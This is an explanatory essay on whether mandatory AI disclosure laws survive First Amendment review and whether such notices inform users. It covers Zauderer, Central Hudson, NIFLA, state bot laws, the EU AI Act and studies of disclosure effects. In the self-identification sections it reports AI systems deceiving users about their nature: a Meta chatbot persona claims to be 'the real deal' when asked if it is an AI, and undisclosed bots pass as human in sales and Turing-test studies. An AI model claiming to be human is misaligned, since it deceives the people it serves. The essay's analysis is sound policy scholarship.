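# Mandatory AI Disclosures: Whether They Survive in Court and Whether They Inform Users

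## The legal tests for compelled disclosure and the steps by which a disclosure informs

A mandatory disclosure is a statement that the law requires a person or company to make, usually to customers or the public, such as an ingredient list, a side-effect warning or a privacy notice. In recent years, American legislatures have required disclosures about artificial intelligence. Some laws require self-identification, a statement by or about an AI system that it is an AI and not a human. Others require sellers to disclose that an algorithm set a price, or require AI developers to publish model documentation, meaning information about how they built, trained, tested or secured a model. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that California requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and the developers of the most advanced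 models to publish safety frameworks too.

Companies argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, forbids the government from forcing them to make AI disclosures. Researchers ask whether anyone reads the notices or behaves differently afterwards. Lawyers and social scientists have mostly studied these issues separately, but they are related because some of the tests that judges apply require a government to prove that its notice works.

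### Why a required notice counts as speech

The American right to free speech includes a right not to speak. In 1943 the Supreme Court stopped West Virginia from making schoolchildren salute the flag. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers that had attacked them, and in 1977 it ruled for a New Hampshire driver who had covered up the state motto on his license plate. Lawyers call statements required by law "compelled speech." A business can invoke the same right when a law requires it to print a statement.

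When that right applies in full, courts use strict scrutiny, the hardest test in First Amendment law, which laws rarely survive. Requiring a message changes the content of what the speaker communicates, so courts class the law as "content-based" and presume it unconstitutional. The government then has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which in practice means that no milder measure would work.

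An ordinary ingredient list would be hard to defend on those terms. It is easier to defend as commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a commercial transaction, such as advertising. The Court did not protect purely commercial speech until 1976, and it has protected it less than other speech since. It chose to protect advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, and a rule that adds facts to an advertisement can be defended on the same ground.

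### The Central Hudson test

In December 1973, with fuel short for the coming winter, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The shortage eased, but in 1977 the Commission extended the ban to conserve energy, and a utility sued. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980) gave the intermediate test for commercial speech its name and its four parts:

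1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not mislead. Speech that fails here gets no protection.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The rule must directly advance that interest.
4. The rule must be no more extensive than necessary to serve it.

The ban failed only the fourth part of the test. Under the third part, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the two interests the Commission had offered, fair electricity rates and conservation. It found the effect of advertising on rates "highly speculative". But it accepted a direct link between the ban and conservation without requiring a study, reasoning that the utility would hardly fight the ban unless it believed that advertising raised its sales.

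The ban went too far because it also barred advertising for heat pumps and other services that might not raise total energy use. The justices added that the Commission could have tried something milder than a ban, such as compelling advertisers to disclose the relative efficiency and expense of the service.

The Court later relaxed the fourth part of the test in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), requiring only a reasonable fit between the rule and its aim. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), it tightened the third part by requiring a government to show that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it.

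### Zauderer review

The most lenient test comes from a case about a newspaper advertisement. In 1982 Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but it didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, which are separate from legal fees. Ohio reprimanded him, partly for that omission.

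In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Zauderer's argument that Ohio had to meet the same burden for requiring a statement as for banning one. Ohio had punished him for a drawing and legal advice in his advertisement, and for leaving out a statement about costs. The Court ruled for Zauderer on the drawing and the advice, and for Ohio on the missing statement. The majority reasoned that the disclosure requirement only made advertisers provide more information and didn't prevent them from conveying any. It added that because commercial speech is protected for its value to consumers, an advertiser's interest in withholding a particular fact is "minimal".

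Under Zauderer review, which follows from that reasoning, the required statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial. In the original case, it concerned the terms on which the lawyer offered his services. The requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome, and it must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception. The U.S. Supreme Court did not require Ohio to show that no milder measure existed, and it allowed the state to address only part of a problem. Ohio also did not need a survey to show that laymen confuse "fees" with "costs", because the Court found the possibility of deception self-evident.

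Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, thought this too loose. He wanted the state to show that the advertising was inherently likely to deceive or had in fact deceived people, and that the required disclosure would directly remedy the deception. The majority disagreed, though part of his position reappeared in 2018.

Put together, the precedents give a judge a rough order of questions:

1. Does the law regulate speech, or conduct that happens to involve speech? A true conduct rule may need only a rational basis, though the line is hard to draw and the Supreme Court has seldom upheld laws on this ground, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*.
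2. Is the required statement commercial speech? If it is not, strict scrutiny applies.
3. Is the statement purely factual and uncontroversial? If it is not, Zauderer review is unavailable and the state has to pass at least the Central Hudson test.
4. Is the requirement justified, and is it light enough? Type size, length and repetition matter here.
5. Does the requirement fit its aim, as closely as the applicable test demands?

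Judges do not always take the questions in order. Some start with Central Hudson, the harder test, and skip the third question if the law passes.

The second question is especially hard for AI laws. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court described commercial speech both as speech proposing a transaction and, more broadly, as expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and audience. A sales chatbot's messages fit both descriptions. A safety report on a company's website proposes no sale, so whether it counts as commercial speech depends largely on whether a judge sees it as information about a product or as the company's opinion on a public issue.

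### NIFLA v. Becerra

Until 2018, a business that challenged a requirement to publish a fact could expect a court to apply Zauderer review and uphold the requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018) made both outcomes less certain. The case concerned California's rules for crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion. Licensed centers had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a phone number. Unlicensed centers had to state, on site and in all their advertising, that they had no medical license.

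Five justices ruled against both notices at the preliminary injunction stage, when judges decide whether to block a law while the case continues, based partly on whether the challenger is likely to win. The licensed notice did not qualify for Zauderer review because it described the state's services rather than the center's own, and because its subject was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". It also could not survive intermediate scrutiny, because most of California's nearly 1,000 community clinics were exempt without explanation and the state could have run an information campaign itself.

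The ruling on the unlicensed notice may matter more for AI, because the majority assumed that Zauderer review applied and California still lost. The U.S. Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the state and required a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical". California offered nothing to suggest that women mistook these centers for licensed clinics, and its lawyer disclaimed that justification at oral argument. The Court also found the notice too burdensome. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement, in some counties in as many as 13 languages.

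The majority added that it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. That sentence has protected most ordinary labels, but it does not define "uncontroversial". Fowler, in *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures*, finds that some lower-court judges had earlier asked only whether the statement was accurate, while others had looked for an ideological dispute behind it. Since NIFLA, as Stenz argues in *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019), even an indisputably true statement can fall outside the lenient test if its topic is divisive.

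It is uncertain how divisive a disclosure must be to count as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about radio-frequency exposure, because the rule did not make the shops take sides in a heated political controversy. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that later panels of the same court found a scientific dispute over whether a chemical causes cancer controversial enough. Under that approach, a required statement about the dangers of AI is vulnerable to legal challenge, since experts disagree about many of them. A required statement that a system is an AI is much less vulnerable.

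### Whether Zauderer review reaches beyond deception

Ohio's rule was meant to prevent deception. Many later disclosure laws have other aims, such as protecting health or telling shoppers where their meat comes from. Most courts apply Zauderer review to those laws too. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that opposes such readings, notes that the Second Circuit likened the standard to a "rational basis test" in an opinion joined by then-Judge Sotomayor. The Second Circuit has since qualified that description.

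The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) also argues that the test should be confined to cases of deception. In its view, governments' long-standing power to punish fraud justified the reduced scrutiny in 1985, and that justification is gone where no one is deceiving anyone. It complains that lower courts have let governments co-author commercial messages in such cases. The holding's reference to "preventing deception of consumers" supports this view. So does the fact that the Supreme Court has upheld disclosures under the test only where misleading advertising was at issue.

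The reasoning behind the holding counts against the narrow reading. If an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding a fact, that interest is still minimal when the state's purpose is protecting health rather than preventing deception. The NIFLA majority's assurance about factual product disclosures is also not limited to preventing deception. The broad reading is probably the better account of the precedents, but the narrow one has started to influence results. In xAI's suit over California's training-data summaries, the trial judge applied the Central Hudson test because the case was so far from misleading advertising.

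### Chiles v. Salazar and how litigants use it

The newest major precedent, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 31, 2026), concerns a ban on speech. Colorado prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, sued. Colorado described therapy as conduct, but Justice Gorsuch replied for the majority that the First Amendment "is no word game". Eight justices held that the lower courts had reviewed the law too leniently. As applied to Chiles, the law restricted speech based on viewpoint, because it allowed her to affirm a client's identity but not to help the client change it. Courts treat viewpoint restrictions as a more serious First Amendment problem than restrictions based on subject.

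The passages about exceptions matter most for disclosure laws. The majority repeated, without mentioning deception, that courts generally apply less searching review to laws requiring "only factual, noncontroversial information" in commercial speech. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would be a harder case, at least in health care. A plain factual notice is therefore about as safe as it was before the decision, but a state that defends a disclosure law as a mere rule of product design or business conduct faces more risk.

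Companies have nonetheless used the decision widely, as Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin recount in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (2026). RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, cited it against a New York law that restricts such tools, arguing that pricing recommendations are advice and therefore speech. New York answered that colluding on prices is unlawful conduct, whereas conversion therapy generally is not. RealPage's motion was still pending in July 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI used similar arguments against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature repealed the contested provisions in May, before any ruling. NetChoice, a trade group for online platforms, reads the decision as the end of a "labeling game" in which states rename speech as conduct. None of these disputes involves a simple factual notice, and none has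 yet produced a result that shows how far courts will extend the decision.

*PhRMA v. O'Day*, a challenge by drug companies to Oregon's price-reporting rules, threatens disclosure laws more directly. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a reporting requirement gets only intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, so long as it corrects "information asymmetries" about particular products. xAI (2026) argued in a brief in the case that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny. On June 22, 2026, the justices invited the federal government's views, which they do in about a dozen cases a term and which is a sign that they are considering review (Morgan, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, 2026).

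The Court has not taken every such case. On November 16, 2026, it declined to hear a challenge to California's rule that medical education courses discuss implicit bias. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Khatibi v. Yip* (2026), would have heard the case, as would Justices Alito and Gorsuch, but taking a case requires four votes.

### "You are talking to an AI" under the three tests

Suppose a law requires every chatbot to open with the sentence "You are talking to an AI", and the chatbot in question sells shoes. The bot's speech is commercial. The required sentence is factual, takes no side in any argument about whether AI is good or dangerous, and is too short to crowd out the seller's own message. After NIFLA, the state must show a harm that is more than hypothetical, which it could do with evidence that customers mistake bots for clerks. With that evidence, the requirement should survive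 Zauderer review, even if the test covers only deception, because a bot that passes for a person deceives the customer.

The state must prove more under the Central Hudson test. Honest dealing is surely a substantial interest, but the state must also show that the sentence directly advances it, which depends on how the sentence affects readers. The shoe company could respond with evidence that its customers already know what they are dealing with, or that they scroll past the line. The state's position is stronger on the fourth part of the test, since a shorter notice is hard to imagine, though the company might object that the law also covers clumsy bots that no one could take for human.

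If the bot instead posts opinions about an election, it is not selling anything, so the judge applies strict scrutiny. The state needs a compelling interest, perhaps the integrity of the vote, and must explain why it could not use a milder rule, such as one that covers only bots whose operators use them to deceive voters. The court could well strike down the same disclosure requirement that was safe when applied to the shoe shop.

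### The steps from notice to action

A disclosure can survive a court challenge without informing anyone. It changes what a user does only if the user notices it, reads it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Each of these five steps can fail separately. People who have repeatedly dismissed the same banner stop noticing it, which researchers call warning fatigue. Someone may read that a model's developers used "synthetic data" without knowing what that means. A user deep in conversation with a fluent bot may take its statement that it is an AI as a joke. And a user who understands and believes the disclosure may have no better product to switch to.

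Losses multiply along the way. The rates in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements.

| Step | Share of remaining users who pass | Users left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60% | 600 |
| Read | 50% | 300 |
| Understand | 80% | 240 |
| Believe | 90% | 216 |
| Act | 20% | 43 |

Each rate applies only to users who passed the previous step, so the final share is the product 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 4.3 percent. If 80 percent of users passed each step, only about a third would complete all five. For every 1,000 users, a brighter banner that raised the first rate from 60 to 90 percent would add about 22 who act, while doubling the last rate would add about 43. Designers tend to work on the banner, which is easier to change.

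Which row of the table matters depends on the law's purpose. A risk warning, a required statement that using a product may cause harm, usually aims to change behavior, so the last row matters. Self-identification arguably succeeds once the user believes it, which gives 216 users. But a user who already knew gains nothing. If 700 of the 1,000 knew from the start, and the same rates hold for everyone, the notice tells only about 65 people something new. California had this problem with the unlicensed clinics because it could not show that anyone lacked the information.

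Some disclosures work even if no ordinary user reads them. One way is through reformulation, in which a producer changes its product because the product must now carry a disclosure. A food company may remove an ingredient to avoid printing its name, and an AI developer that must list its data sources may drop an embarrassing one. Disclosures also reach users through intermediaries, the experts, journalists, regulators or competitors who read a disclosure and act on it or pass it on. A single competent journalist who reads a safety framework may be enough to inform the public about it. Model documentation depends heavily on intermediaries. The notice "You are talking to an AI" gives experts nothing to analyze, so its effect depends almost entirely on the user in the chat.

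### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the fullest case against disclosure mandates in an article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), and a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandated disclosure requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them well, and users have to find, understand and apply them. Many people do not want to make another unfamiliar decision and would rather skip the material. Disclosures also accumulate, and no one has time for all of them, even if each is reasonable by itself.

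Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simplifying disclosures, the usual remedy, helps much, because a short summary of something as complicated as a mortgage or a course of treatment leaves out things that matter. They argue that legislatures keep mandating disclosure because it costs the treasury little, offends few people, and lets lawmakers show that they have responded to a scandal. When a mandate fails, lawmakers require a longer or better disclosure. In their view, the main harm is that the notice takes the place of a rule that would have protected people.

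George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman acknowledge in their review *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014) that limited attention and poor judgment of probabilities can weaken a disclosure or even reverse its effect. But they find that in many cases disclosure affects the providers of information more than the recipients, for better or worse. A company that must publish an unflattering number may improve it before any customer looks, but an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer to give slanted advice. They also report that simple, standardized and vivid formats help.

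In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compare transparency policies in fields from finance to public health. They argue that a policy works when the information fits into a decision people already make, at the moment they make it, and when companies can see customers responding and have reason to respond in turn. Their favorite example was the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants post in their windows. In an influential 2003 study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited these letter grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. The example is much weaker now, because Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed in 2019 that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that neighboring counties that had changed nothing saw the same decline.

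Defenders of disclosure explain well how it could work, but their evidence that it has worked is weaker. Critics are persuasive about long notices for hard decisions. They are less persuasive about a short statement that requires no decision, and AI self-identification is close to that. They also assume that a stronger rule was available, which is doubtful where the legislature would otherwise have done nothing.

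### When a government must prove that its notice works

Evidence about readers matters least under Zauderer review. The Court did not require a survey in Zauderer itself (1985). The NIFLA majority later demanded proof of a problem, but that is easier to supply than proof that a disclosure solves it. A state that can show real confusion about bots may not have to show that users read the disclosure.

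Under the Central Hudson test, the state must show that its rule directly advances its aim. How much proof this requires is disputed. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group for makers of dietary supplements, argued in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Second Circuit had accepted "common sense" in place of evidence and so widened a split among the appeals courts. The 1980 Central Hudson decision gives some support to relying on common sense, at least where the link is as direct as the one between advertising and sales.

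Under strict scrutiny, the government cannot rely on intuition to justify a law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's restrictions on violent video games for minors, partly because the state's studies found correlations but could not show that the games caused harm.

The evidence a state needs also depends on its declared purpose. Evidence that people notice and understand a disclosure may be enough if the purpose is to inform them, but if it is to change their behavior, the state needs evidence that they act on the disclosure, which is the last step and often the one where the most people are lost. In 2012 an appeals court rejected graphic cigarette warnings under the Central Hudson test for lack of evidence that they would reduce smoking. In 2024 another appeals court upheld a later set against a First Amendment challenge under Zauderer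 review, which required no such evidence.

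## Laws that make bots say they are bots

California was the first state to pass a law on bot self-identification. People often describe the law, SB 1001, which took effect on July 1, 2019, as a rule that bots must say they are bots. It is much narrower than that. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) prohibits one kind of deception, and anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously escapes liability. A person or company breaks the law only by doing all of the following:

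1. It uses a bot, meaning an online account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
2. It intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity.
3. Its purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message.
4. It wants to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election.

Suppose a shoe shop names its chatbot Emma and gives it a photograph of a smiling woman. The shop has hidden that Emma is software, but if the bot quotes the right prices, the shop hasn't deceived anyone about the content of the messages, so the law arguably does not apply. *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that recommends the law as a template, concedes that the text should specify whether it contains one intent requirement or two. The law more naturally reads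 as having two, so ordinary customer-service bots would not have to identify themselves unless the operator is also lying about something else.

Amendments narrowed the law. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, recount that the state Senate first voted for a bill covering any bot used to mislead people, and that the Assembly then confined it to sales and elections. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, an early version also gave platforms 72 hours to decide whether to label or remove an account that users had reported as a bot. The final law puts no duty on platforms' service providers. The Institute also says the law covers only sites with at least 10 million monthly American visitors. But the enacted text uses that figure only to define the platforms whose service providers are exempt, so the law also covers a bot on a small shop's website.

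SB 1001 has no enforcement clause. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* explains that individuals cannot sue under it directly, though regulators and plaintiffs may try to use the state's unfair competition law. No enforcement action under SB 1001 appears to have become public in more than seven years. This is not very surprising, because a prosecutor would have to find the operator and prove intent, and an operator who deceives customers about the content of a sales message has probably broken older false advertising laws, which are easier to use.

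The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have turned the law into a general duty by dropping the intent requirement and covering any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Operators would have had to ensure that the bot identified itself in its first message and answered truthfully when someone asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes tests by the magazine WIRED in which a Meta chatbot modeled on the chef Roy Choi, asked whether it was an AI, replied "I'm the real deal, baby!" The messages were labeled on screen as AI-generated. Microsoft supported the bill, the committee knew of no opposition, and the Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but it stalled in another committee that August.

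### Utah, Maine and the European Union

Under Utah rules in effect since May 7, 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must say so if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know (Utah Legislature, 2025). The weakness of this design is that customers who are completely fooled have no reason to ask, so the rule doesn't inform them. Members of licensed occupations must disclose without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, roughly those in which the AI collects sensitive information and gives advice that someone might use to make an important decision. An earlier version of the rules also covered dealings between businesses and with employees, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

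The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) prohibit using a chatbot in trade in a way that may lead a "reasonable consumer" to believe it is human, unless the business gives clear and conspicuous notice. The law does not require proof of intent. According to CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, the rule took effect on September 23, 2025, and covers both voice and text. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1,000.

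Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has generally required providers, the companies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, to design those systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise that one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the bot an "assistant". An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must also disclose whom it is acting for. Providers should fit the notice to the setting to limit warning fatigue, which the Commission calls "banner blindness".

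A provider may skip the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly and puts the burden of showing obviousness on the provider. There must be "almost no doubt left", and it isn't enough that consumers generally know chatbots exist. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk bot whose replies people may take for a person's does not. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons complained that the standard in the draft guidelines was too abstract to give much help to small companies without lawyers. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for mistakes. The transitional relief that EU lawmakers were considering in mid-2026 concerned a separate duty to mark generated content, according to Greenberg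 Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026).

All four laws are in force in December 2026:

| Law | Who has the duty | When a notice is due | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Whoever uses the bot | When the user of the bot means to deceive someone about its identity and its message, for a sale or a vote | July 2019 |
| Utah | Businesses dealing with consumers; licensed occupations | When a consumer clearly asks; at the start of high-risk interactions | May 2025, in its current form |
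| Maine | Anyone using a chatbot in trade | When a reasonable consumer might think it human | September 2025 |
| EU, Article 50(1) | The provider | By the first interaction, unless the AI's nature is obvious | August 2026 |

The shoe shop's bot, Emma, has a woman's photograph and quotes accurate prices. It probably needs no notice in California and needs one in Utah only if a customer asks. In Maine and the EU, it needs one from the start. If the shop replaced the photograph with a cartoon shoe and made the bot talk in rhyme, it might not need a notice in Maine. A European provider would be unwise to rely on the EU's exception if its bot is open to the general public.

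### Sales bots and political bots in court

A short, factual notice from a sales bot should pass Zauderer review. The sales part of SB 1001 is even more likely to survive, because it applies only to operators who intend to deceive customers, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Maine's law is also in a strong position, because it applies when a bot is likely to deceive. Lamo and Calo are wary of bot laws in general, but they consider a notice for commercial bots reasonable, much like the Federal Trade Commission's rule that influencers disclose who pays them.

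Disclosure laws are harder to defend when they cover bots that sell nothing. Lamo and Calo give the example of @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts tiny story ideas and may or may not be automated. Not knowing is part of the fun, and it is hard to see what public interest would justify making the artist reveal the answer. They conclude that a law covering all bots in all settings would need a separate justification for each setting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised much the same objection to AB 410.

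The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) argues that the bill applied regardless of what a bot talked about, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. To support the second claim, it quotes an early 2018 Second Circuit decision about charities that had to report their donors to the state. That decision is weak support because a few months later the Supreme Court decided NIFLA, which treated a scripted notice as content-based, and in 2021 it struck down California's own donor-reporting rule. The committee also suggests that generative AI's output may be too remote from any human speaker to get full First Amendment protection, a question courts have not settled.

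Disclosure laws for political bots also raise a problem with the right to speak anonymously. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, signing some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because its law required campaign literature to carry the author's name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for her and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". A bot notice is much less intrusive than Ohio's rule because it reveals that a bot is speaking but not who is behind the account.

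Enforcing these laws can force anonymous speakers to identify themselves. Lamo and Calo imagine an eccentric Twitter account that keeps criticizing a local politician, who suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor. If a person runs the account, they may have to come forward to prove it, and so lose the anonymity that McIntyre protected. None of the bills Lamo and Calo examined gave people a way to prove they were human without revealing their identity. SB 1001 doesn't either, though its intent requirement would at least make a prosecutor hesitate.

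That intent requirement helps the state less with elections than with sales, because courts have often protected false political statements, while the Constitution doesn't protect lies told to sell a product. California could reply that the Supreme Court has accepted disclosure rules for elections that it would not accept elsewhere. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight justices upheld a requirement that political advertisements name their sponsors, under a standard somewhat less demanding than strict scrutiny. The state would still have to show that the notice helps. Lamo and Calo point out that political bots do much of their harm through their numbers, by inflating a candidate's following or making a topic trend, and that labeled bots can do this too. A law review comment, *I Smell a Bot*, recommends expanding the commercial part of the statute so that lawmakers no longer appear to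 target political speech.

No one appears to have tested these arguments by bringing a First Amendment challenge to SB 1001 or to the Utah or Maine law, although the industry readily sues over other notices. On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued over New York's warning messages for social media, which Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes as making websites speak for the state. Companies have less reason to challenge bot laws because these laws dictate no opinion, nobody seems to enforce California's, and many companies disclose anyway. The election half of SB 1001 is probably the most vulnerable provision, but a challenger would first have to find a political operator willing to tell a judge that it wants to present its bots as people.

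### Whether people learn that they face a machine

After NIFLA, a state has to show that the problem its disclosure law addresses is real, and with bots it can. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a human and a machine at once for five minutes, then pick the human. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. So a truthful notice would tell many users something they didn't know.

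It is less clear how often people notice a disclosure in ordinary use. Most experiments tell participants plainly what they are talking to, so they measure how people respond to the information, not whether they would have noticed it. A spoken sentence at the start of a phone call is hard to miss, and the disclosure in the phone experiment described below had such a large effect that most customers must have heard and believed it. That result doesn't show that people would notice small gray type above a chat window.

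Users may also disbelieve a notice when the bot contradicts it, as the Meta chef did. A duty to answer truthfully, like Utah's, addresses that problem directly in a way that a label alone doesn't.

### Whether they then treat the same help as worse

The best-known evidence on how disclosure affects sales comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and Zhe Qu. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a skilled worker, an inexperienced worker or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as the skilled workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by 79.7 percent.

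Customers were curter with the disclosed bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Sales fell less when the disclosure came later, and among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI in 2026, so the figure is a doubtful guide to the effect now. It also does not show that customers were worse off for declining. The company was selling loans, and someone who hangs up on an automated loan offer may be making a good decision.

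*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (2019), by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, measures the loss more cleanly, using a game. Roughly 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Some played with a person and others with a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and lied to others. Bots that people took for human got more cooperation than real humans did, but they lost that advantage when people knew they were bots, and participants remained distrustful even after many rounds with a cooperative partner. Less cooperation also lowered the human players' own scores in this game.

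Studies of emotional support find the same pattern. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak varied who wrote a reply and who participants thought had written it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Matan Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them.

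Whether this is prejudice depends on what people want from the reply. If they want useful words, they have no good reason to rate the same words lower when an AI wrote them. If they want to know that another person has taken the trouble to think about them, the AI's reply lacks that, and the notice corrects a mistake that matters to them. The second reading seems at least as plausible when people are seeking comfort, but much less plausible when they are asking about a delivery date.

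Disclosure does not always make people respond worse to a bot. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with an AI that argued against it. The study presented the AI to some as a machine and to others as a human expert, and belief fell about equally in both groups. Nika Mozafari, Welf Weiger and Maik Hammerschmidt, in *Trust Me, I'm a Bot* (2022), found that disclosure hurt customer loyalty when the service mattered a lot to the customer, but helped when the bot failed to solve the problem. Customers may be more forgiving of a failure when they know they are dealing with a machine.

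*The Transparency Dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16 percent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. The experiments studied people who use AI tools, so the results apply only loosely to bots that identify themselves. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when people admitted it themselves, so the shoe shop could lose more trust by staying silent and getting caught than by disclosing.

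### Lost sales, compliance and undue burden

If a notice cuts sales by anything close to 80 percent, companies have a strong reason to avoid it or make it easy to miss. Suppose an undisclosed bot makes 50 sales per 1,000 conversations at a profit of $100 each. With the drop that Luo and colleagues measured, disclosure would cost the company about $4,000, or $4 per conversation. A penalty of $1,000 per violation, as in AB 410, would outweigh that if the state punished more than one in 250 undisclosed conversations. Without any enforcement, disclosure depends on companies' consciences and their fear of exposure.

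Delaying disclosure is a more respectable way for businesses to limit lost sales. Late disclosure reduced the loss in the sales calls, and Utah lets most businesses wait until someone asks. The EU prevents this delay by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction. That is the right choice if the aim is to inform people before they decide how much to trust a bot, but it also costs sellers the most.

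A company could cite the same 80 percent figure in court and argue that a notice that eliminates most of its sales is unduly burdensome. The argument should fail for ordinary sales bots. The concern in Zauderer and NIFLA was that a requirement might chill speech or drown out the speaker's own message, and a one-line notice does neither. If customers leave because they learn they are talking to a bot, that fact evidently matters to them, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a fact as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice. The study would help the state under the Central Hudson test, because it shows that a notice can reach people and change what they do.

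The company's better argument is that customers are prejudiced against bots, so the notice makes them think worse of service that is just as good. This argument has some precedent. In 1996 the Second Circuit blocked Vermont from requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because regulators had found no meaningful difference in the milk and consumer curiosity alone did not justify the label. But Vermont was not trying to correct a deception. A customer who thinks Emma is a woman in a call center already has a false belief, often one the seller has encouraged.

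The harm a label can do to speech deserves more weight outside commerce. The Knight First Amendment Institute warns that a bot label may weaken the speech it is attached to, and could get an account removed because some platforms ban all bots. A shoe shop that loses a sale can advertise another way, but a satirist whose joke depends on readers wondering whether an account is a bot may have no other way to tell it.

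## Labels on AI-generated election media

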